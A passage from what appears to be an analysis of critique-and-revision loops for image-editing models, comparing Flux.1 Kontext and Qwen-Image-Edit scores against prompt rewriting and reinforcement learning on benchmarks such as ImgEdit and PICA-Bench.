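| Original request | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| Request rewritten in advance | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Critique and revision | 48.1 | 55.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with the same judge | 44.3 | 54.1 |

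A better-worded request alone produces more than half of Flux.1 Kontext's improvement, while most of Qwen-Image-Edit's improvement depends on the loop. The control makes only one image, so part of the loop's advantage may come from having a second attempt. Generating a second image from the original request and keeping the better one would separate the two effects.

On general editing, the loop scored 4.01 and 4.43 on ImgEdit, slightly above reinforcement learning with the same judge. The paper's tables list the loop and reinforcement learning as alternatives, but its text describes these loop results as coming from generators already trained with reinforcement learning. If the text is right, the results show that revision adds to the gains from that training, but not that it can replace it.

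Wang and colleagues suggest that generators can often do better than their prompts allow, and that a critique helps them do so. The PICA-Bench results for reflections are consistent with that, as the loop raised Flux.1 Kontext from 43.8 to 51.4 and Qwen-Image-Edit from 49.1 to 61.6. But both models' scores fell slightly for refraction, the bending of light through glass or water, which suggests that even a correct critique is of little use if the generator can't draw the effect properly.

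Revision also works for text, as in the EnGRICH experiments. Such a loop could use EQA-RM's critique of the answer about the chairs, but not its critique of the backpack answer, which names no fault.
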